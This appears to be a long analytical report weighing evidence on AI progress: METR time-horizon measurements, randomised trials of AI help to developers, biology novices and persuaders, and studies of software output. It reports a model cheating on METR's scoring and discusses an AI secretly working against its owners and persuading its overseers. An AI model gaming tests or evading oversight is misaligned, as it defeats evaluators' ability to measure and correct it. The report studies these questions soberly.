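METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 289 minutes and an 80% chance of completing tasks of 27 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. The chance of success then halves with each additional length *T*, so that *p*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>. With *T* at 289 minutes, this predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore less reliable on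 short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. The choice of curve matters a great deal at high reliability. At 99% success, the horizon is about seven seconds on METR's curve and four minutes on the other, though neither figure deserves much trust because hardly any of the data come from tasks that short.

### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for selected models. The first four come from the table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

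| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The individual figures are much less certain than they look. GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, so the change of tasks alone raised its horizon by more than half. The same change raised Claude Opus 4.5's by only about a tenth. In March 2026 METR also lowered its values for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too steep. When a suite contains few tasks that a strong model fails, a curve that is too flat overestimates the model's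 50% horizon. These adjustments are far too small to explain a rise from minutes to hours.

METR's original paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on that update, used a current doubling time of about three and a half months, which multiplies the horizon by roughly ten each year, compared with 3.3 at the seven-month rate. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a 2,000-hour working year in spring 2030 if it doubles every seven months, and at the end of 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study that extends the trend in the same way, calls its dates an extrapolation and not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

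By the spring of 2026, METR's task suite had become too easy for the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating also complicated METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June it published three, which differed by how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and said they were not robust. Cheating helps most on long tasks, where an honest solution is hardest. Counting those runs as successes therefore raises the measured success rate on long tasks, while counting them as failures makes it fall to 50% at a much shorter task length.

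On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The Information reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months, figures relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They fit the older figures fairly well, since going from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September takes 1.7 doublings, or one every four months.

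### Few long tasks and fewer human times

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people use the chart to argue that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The AI Futures Project called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Because these arguments rely so heavily on the chart, it needs to be reliable for the longest tasks, where it has the least data.

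The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million.

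For tasks without reliable human times, METR relies on expert estimates or on how long its own testers took. METR discloses this, but the problem gets worse as time horizons grow. Many of the tasks added in November have estimated durations, so a claim that a model can do a week's work may partly rest on an estimate that the work takes a week, and software developers' estimates are often inaccurate.

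*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data and finds that human time predicts fairly well how hard a task is for AI, but that the relationship bends for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in task length may therefore add more difficulty at some lengths than at others, so the series does not show how much harder month-long tasks will be than week-long ones.

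Sceptics often say that exponential growth in the real world always levels off, and METR's data on task length can't rule out a ceiling. In 2025 METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. METR explains that it did not try to fit a curve that levels off because such a curve looks exponential in its early part, so small differences in the data would put its ceiling almost anywhere. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but anybody who extends the trend for years is assuming that none is near.

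### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus has objected to the choice of a 50% success rate. Few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time, and the harm from an agent's failure can outweigh the time it would have saved. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks with reliable human completion times, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. It adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher reliability.

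The reply holds over several years but not always over several months. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes when it came out in August 2025. Three months later Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon on the same suite, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. A reader who saw only the 50% figure would have thought that agents had become twice as useful, while someone who needed them to be right four times out of five would have noticed almost no difference. By the spring of 2026 the longer trend had resumed, and Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours.

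A 50% horizon is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The model could do some kinds of work and not others, so a user who learns which kinds it can do will succeed much more than half the time.

### Tidy tasks and real work

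METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Its researchers have since found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different starting points. They expect horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a 16-hour horizon in programming might have a horizon of a few minutes elsewhere.

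The comparison may overstate progress in programming, because a program could score all of METR's original tasks, and such tasks suit how developers train reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in 2024, about when reasoning models appeared, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR has tested that worry. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the November update, which included tasks that call for judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor called the more creative tests a welcome change and said he was not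 surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

Real programming is also messier than a test. METR says its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result and not just whether it passed automated tests. These findings don't measure whether agents save developers time.

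Companies have begun to publish their own figures. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 29% for building environments to train and test models and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

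These figures put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work at no more than about three hours, while METR's new tasks suggest about forty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's chart at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

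Naam is right about the present level, though his multiples overstate the error in METR's measurement. He mentions an estimate that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people whose times METR uses. If so, most of the gap exists because the two sides count different people's hours, and a factor of three or four remains. Other people, not METR, made the long projections, inferring time horizons from a general index of AI capability after METR had stopped vouching for its own figures.

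OpenAI's data also fit badly with his claim about speed. In March its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by the autumn they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they finish about a quarter of the time has more than doubled in little over half a year. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate. Both findings can be true, because even short tasks often fail for reasons mostly unrelated to length. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they ask agents to do as the models improved. That could hide progress if they now assign harder tasks, or exaggerate it if they have learned which tasks to avoid.

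In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff actually do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. A model can therefore lead on the usual measures and still fall short of what a small research organisation expects of its staff.

### Which predictions the series bears on

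The series most clearly contradicts claims that models have stopped improving. Ed Zitron wrote in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier and had "the same efficacy". On a single set of tasks, the best 50% horizon in METR's table rose from one hour in February 2025 to more than five hours in November. Even if METR's correction cut the later figure by a fifth, the increase would be more than fourfold. Luu notes that Zitron has since admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026.

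Progress in programming also counts against Marcus's November 2024 statement that language models had reached diminishing returns, because the horizon doubled faster after that date than before it. As with mathematics, he can fairly reply that scale alone did not produce the gains, but a company or an attacker using the model benefits from them either way.

The boldest warners got some of the timing wrong. The steepest line in *AI 2027* had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, a commenter on tdo's post doubted that any model would get near it in time, and he was right, since Claude Opus 4.5 managed 27 minutes in November. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months after the deadline, on a revised suite, so the miss did not prove that the forecast was baseless.

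To do an AI researcher's job by 2027, as forecast, a model would need more than the ability to complete longer tasks. Research includes choosing what to work on and recognising a bad result, and the November tests suggest that models are still weak at such things. The time-horizon series also can't test Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, because that prediction concerns what companies do with the models. It provides little evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion, because they expected organisations to cause the delay.

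### Why a longer horizon is not a measure of danger

People who warn about AI often cite the chart because the scenarios they fear involve an AI carrying out a long plan. A model that can't finish an hour's work unaided is unlikely to run a secret campaign lasting months. A short horizon is therefore reassuring, but horizons have been getting longer every few months. But the chart only measures how difficult a task a model can complete when asked. It doesn't measure what the model would do unasked, or whether people would notice and stop it.

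The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A criminal who uses an agent to break into computers can often try again after a failure, so even a modest success rate is useful. If attempts were independent, five tries with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a lower figure, because the model failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. For an AI secretly working against its owners, one discovered mistake could end the attempt, so the relevant figure would be its horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher, which METR can't measure.

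Task length also doesn't capture the danger of many agents working at once. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could split them up. That rule is right for measuring difficulty, but an attack on thousands of poorly protected computers might consist of such small jobs, and a company running thousands of agents at once could carry it out with a model whose time horizon is an hour.

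The cheating that spoiled the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the difference most clearly. If METR counts a run in which the model exploited the scoring as a failure, the model's horizon gets shorter and it looks less capable on the chart. But people who fear a loss of control have been warning about just this kind of behaviour, in which a model looks for ways round the rules its testers set.

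## Randomised trials of what AI adds to human performance

A time horizon measures what a model can do by itself, but people who use AI mostly do part of the work themselves. Even a very capable model may help them little if they ask it for the wrong thing, miss its mistakes or could have done just as well alone. A benchmark can't show whether people do better with AI, because it has no comparison group working without AI. Comparing users with non-users at work doesn't settle this either, since early adopters may already have been better or more motivated workers.

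In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide who may use AI, or on which tasks. The two groups of people or tasks should then be alike on average except for the AI, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, the AI is the likely cause. Critics have long argued that test scores overstate how useful AI is, and a trial is the most direct way to check.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

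*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, in pieces of no more than two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because they had described the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

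The researchers measured the change in time,

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative *S* means that AI made the work faster. The developers had predicted −24%. The measured value was +19%, and yet when the trial was over they still believed it had been about −20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, took 119 and remembered 80.

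Outsiders' predictions were even less accurate. The researchers asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict the result. The economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and the specialists expected 38%. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that AI is overstated, at least as to its usefulness in early 2025, because those who overrated the tools included people in the industry and the tools' own users.

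The size of the slowdown is much less certain, with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 2% to 39%. The raw times differed by 34%, but the developers had predicted that the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI would be slightly harder, so the researchers corrected for that.

Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI allowed, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could seldom add to what they knew, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years.

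Becker and colleagues warned against generalising their results to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. Fortune wrote that the research "challenges the dominant narrative" of AI making workplaces more efficient. That was fair, but a study of 16 experts working on code they knew very well is weak evidence about other workers.

An earlier trial at Google had found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers there the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide confidence interval. Because the researchers set the task, no engineer had the advantage of five years' work on the code. That may explain much of the difference in results, although the tools also differed.

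### A trial that lost its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so the data do not rule out that AI made no difference to either group.

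METR also said the data were an unreliable guide, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience. Some developers ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any one task had taken.

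Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts three of them to one hour but doesn't speed up the other seven. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 73, a saving of 27%. But if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial because they would hate doing them by hand, the researchers will measure no saving.

METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the true gain, which is reasonable, but nobody knows by how much. A reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speed-up in METR's data at 6%. With values deliberately chosen to favour AI, to see how much selection might conceal, its estimate rises to about 20%, though this was not meant as a best guess. Some enthusiasts overstated the second trial's result, much as sceptics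 could overstate the first's, by reporting that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, replied that METR had not claimed this.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR expected this gap, because people use AI for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at the published work of two of them and judged both claims too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

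Randomised trials became harder to run as the tools became more popular, and surveys depend on the kind of self-assessment that the 2025 trial had shown to be badly wrong. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, setting the tasks itself, and randomising AI access by developer instead of by task. Randomising by developer would stop participants from withholding particular tasks but would probably deter more of them from taking part.

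### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many people who warn about AI fear that it will help people with little training make biological weapons. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This made the fear more plausible but did not show that a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run between June and August 2025 by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. It then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety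 filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, given only a goal for each task. The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to draw a conclusion from, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The uncertainty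 range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance of success.

People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even where few people in either group finished. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, highlights this "positive trend".

Critics can fairly cite the trial as a case where high test scores did not translate into practical help. The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by a different team, reports large gains for novices who used models of about the same generation to answer biology questions on a computer, with some reaching expert level or beyond. So the obstacle in the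 trial was probably the bench work, or the step from a good answer to a correct action.

But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but only 6.6% did, leaving too few successes to compare reliably. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result therefore does not rule out substantial help, but warners cannot claim that the trial found any, and the pooled estimate makes an average gain much above 2.6 times unlikely.

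The trial also left out some of the difficulties a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could take much longer than eight weeks and get more practice with the models. The low average is also weak evidence of what the most able beginners could do, and the researchers warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

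Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. In 2022, superforecasters had badly underestimated how high models would score on tests, but these forecasters overestimated how much the models would help people. We would expect this pattern if models' test scores improve faster than their usefulness.

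The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results, and only nine of the 65 who answered both times raised their estimate.

### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

People who warn about AI also worry about persuasion, because an AI that is good at it might win over the people overseeing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers came from Oxford, two other universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

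In this design the AI replaced a person, whereas in the developer and biology trials it assisted one. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or AI persuader and did not tell them which. Other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political, to measure how much ratings changed without persuasion.

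Fifty-six of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI moved them a further 4.6 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 career conversations, did 5.9 points worse than the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The gap then narrowed to 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

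In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people's views changed, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The speed advantage matters in practice, even if a critic could credit it to typing rather than argument, because nobody who uses AI to persuade people has any reason to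 slow it down. A dishonest user also has little reason to check claims if the audience can't tell true ones from false ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. The setting suited AI, because the human persuaders were strangers working only in text and could not paste in prepared answers. Friends, or people talking face to face, might do better against AI.

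The study comes close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI would not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It does not refute the forecast, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice and changing one's mind about a policy need not be a sacrifice at all. But people who believed the forecast because they doubted that AI could out-argue professionals now have less reason to believe it.

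### Old models, small samples and short training

When a trial finds little benefit from AI, the usual objections from people who warn about AI are that the models were old, too few people took part, or the participants had too little practice. The table compares the four trials on model age and number of participants.

| Trial | People | Result | Age of the models when the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
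| Developers, first trial | 16 | 19% slower with AI | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 months |
| Developers, second trial | 57 | 18% and 4% faster, both uncertain | Late-2025 tools, a few months |
| Biology novices | 153 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Claude Opus 4.1, the newest, 6 months |
| Persuasion | 6,923 | AI beat every group of people | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months |

The small-sample objection is strongest for the biology trial. For the developers, it means the slowdown may have been slight, but there is still a gap between what they believed and what happened. Lack of practice is a weaker explanation. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and in the biology trial people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Still, 50 hours is not long to learn a new way of working, and 40% of the novices with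 AI never uploaded a photograph of their experiment to a model.

In the persuasion study, by contrast, the researchers had already found out which instructions made a model persuasive, and the model then acted alone. The programmers and novices had to get useful answers from the model and judge them. Critics are right that people often fail to get the full benefit of a model, but this gives no protection when the AI does the whole job, as an agent may when it writes messages or attacks a computer. It matters more in a laboratory, where someone still has to handle the cells.

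Each set of results was already a little out of date when it appeared. When METR released its first developer trial in July 2025, Anthropic was already selling a newer model, Claude Opus 4. The biology results came out in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons on software tasks grow three- or fourfold in six months, though AI's help in a laboratory may not have grown as fast. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the biology trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on this danger now concerns systems more than a year old. Forecasters who had seen the results expected only 7% of an AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat.

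In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the biology trial, explained the delay. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. He suggested running such trials about every six months and using them to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict anything. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, so adding another model to a future trial would be fairly cheap.

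Righetti's plan assumes that a company can act on a bad result that arrives months after release. The company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

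## AI in real use: software output, jobs and AI research

A randomised trial can show whether AI helps someone finish a task, but not whether a company then sells more, hires fewer people or invents things faster. The critics' best economic argument is that even very capable models would affect the economy slowly, because firms have to reorganise, customers have to want the result, and people still have to do whatever the models can't. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take decades. If they are right, a warning of sudden upheaval can be wrong even if the test scores behind it are correct.

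The events of 2025 seemed to support this argument. That January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" within months and "materially change the output of companies". A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this had happened. He granted that agents had become very good at programming, but said nothing comparable had appeared for other work. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying unsuccessfully to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

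Gary Marcus told Newport that language models would never be capable of what the companies had promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, preferred to speak of a "Decade of the Agent". If he is right, the effects should appear late and start in programming, so software is the first place to look.

### One company's doubled output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company would measure output as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

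Before the target, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Other things had changed in those months, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record, and with colleagues whose AI use did not change at the same time. In simplified form, their preferred model is

log *y*<sub>*it*</sub> = α<sub>*i*</sub> + δ<sub>*t*</sub> + β *Adopted*<sub>*it*</sub> + γ log(1 + *Use*<sub>*i*,*t*−1</sub>)

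where *y*<sub>*it*</sub> is the number of pull requests developer *i* made in month *t*, α<sub>*i*</sub> is that developer's usual level, and δ<sub>*t*</sub> is whatever affected everyone that month. *Adopted* is 1 in months when the developer used AI tools and 0 otherwise. *Use* is the amount of AI-written code the developer had accumulated by the month before. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use. At the level of use in April 2026 the last two terms add up to 0.38, and e<sup>0.38</sup> = 1.46, so the model credits AI with a 46% rise.

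The model attributes the rest of the doubling to calendar time, but AI may account for some of that too, because AI use across the company rose steeply in early 2026. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

Engineers with a target to meet could have split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers caution that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplished.

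The company kept up partly by having people read less of its code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly drop. But the case matters to people who worry about losing oversight of AI, because reviewers gave up much of the checking for lack of time, without anyone first showing that it was unnecessary.

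The firm was close to an ideal case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down on large, old projects they knew well.

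### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a non-adopter in the same year might have been using AI privately. They measured the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

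Three generations of AI coding tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone) together raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes, by an estimated 180%. The estimated increase was only 50% for the number of projects people worked on and 30% for releases, or versions packaged for users.

The researchers explain the shrinking gain with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production needs both the output of the stage before and human effort, and more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The output of stage *s* is

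*y*<sub>*s*</sub> = [α *y*<sub>*s*−1</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α) *e*<sub>*s*</sub><sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where *y*<sub>*s*−1</sub> is what arrives from the stage before and *e*<sub>*s*</sub> is the human effort at this stage. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated α at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

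Autocomplete is the simplest test of the model because it helps only with writing code. It raised lines written by 228%, to 3.28 times the old level. If lines written and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays fixed, the number of files changed becomes (0.75 × 3.28<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup> = 1.54, a rise of 54%. In the table, each result is an input to the next stage.

| Stage | Measured rise with autocomplete | Rise from the formula |
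|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The researchers chose the formula's two parameters to match these figures, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. Under the formula, releases would rise by less than 10% even if AI wrote unlimited code at no cost, as long as people did everything else as before. Bigger gains require AI to do some of the later work too. Agents do some of it, and those that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the gap between code and finished software may narrow as AI takes over more of the reviewing and releasing.

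The doubling of output at one company is therefore compatible with the 30% rise in releases. He and colleagues counted pull requests, the fourth of the six stages in the table. At that stage, Demirer and colleagues found a 2.5-fold rise for people using all three kinds of tool, which is larger than the company's increase. The two studies roughly agree on pull requests, but only Demirer and colleagues also counted releases.

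The figure for releases leaves out people who had never published a program before, because the method needs an earlier level for comparison. App store counts include them. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But people did not use new apps more. New apps' total ratings or downloads in their first three months were flat or falling in the Apple, Android and Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

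The critics' argument holds up well here, though for a limited period. Agents had been widely available for only about a year when the data ended, and three months is a short time for an app to find users. The app stores also exclude the software that companies write for themselves. If the new apps are useful, their audiences should grow within a year or two as their makers improve them. A second possibility is that users' attention is already full, in which case even good apps would struggle. Demirer thinks some of the trouble is that people have to step in for tasks that AI does badly, as he told MIT Sloan's Brian Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

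### Freelance projects

Newport's complaint was mainly about work other than programming. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, tests agents on such work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture and video animation, totaling more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has up to 24 hours to complete each project. Human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the judges consider the AI's version at least as good.

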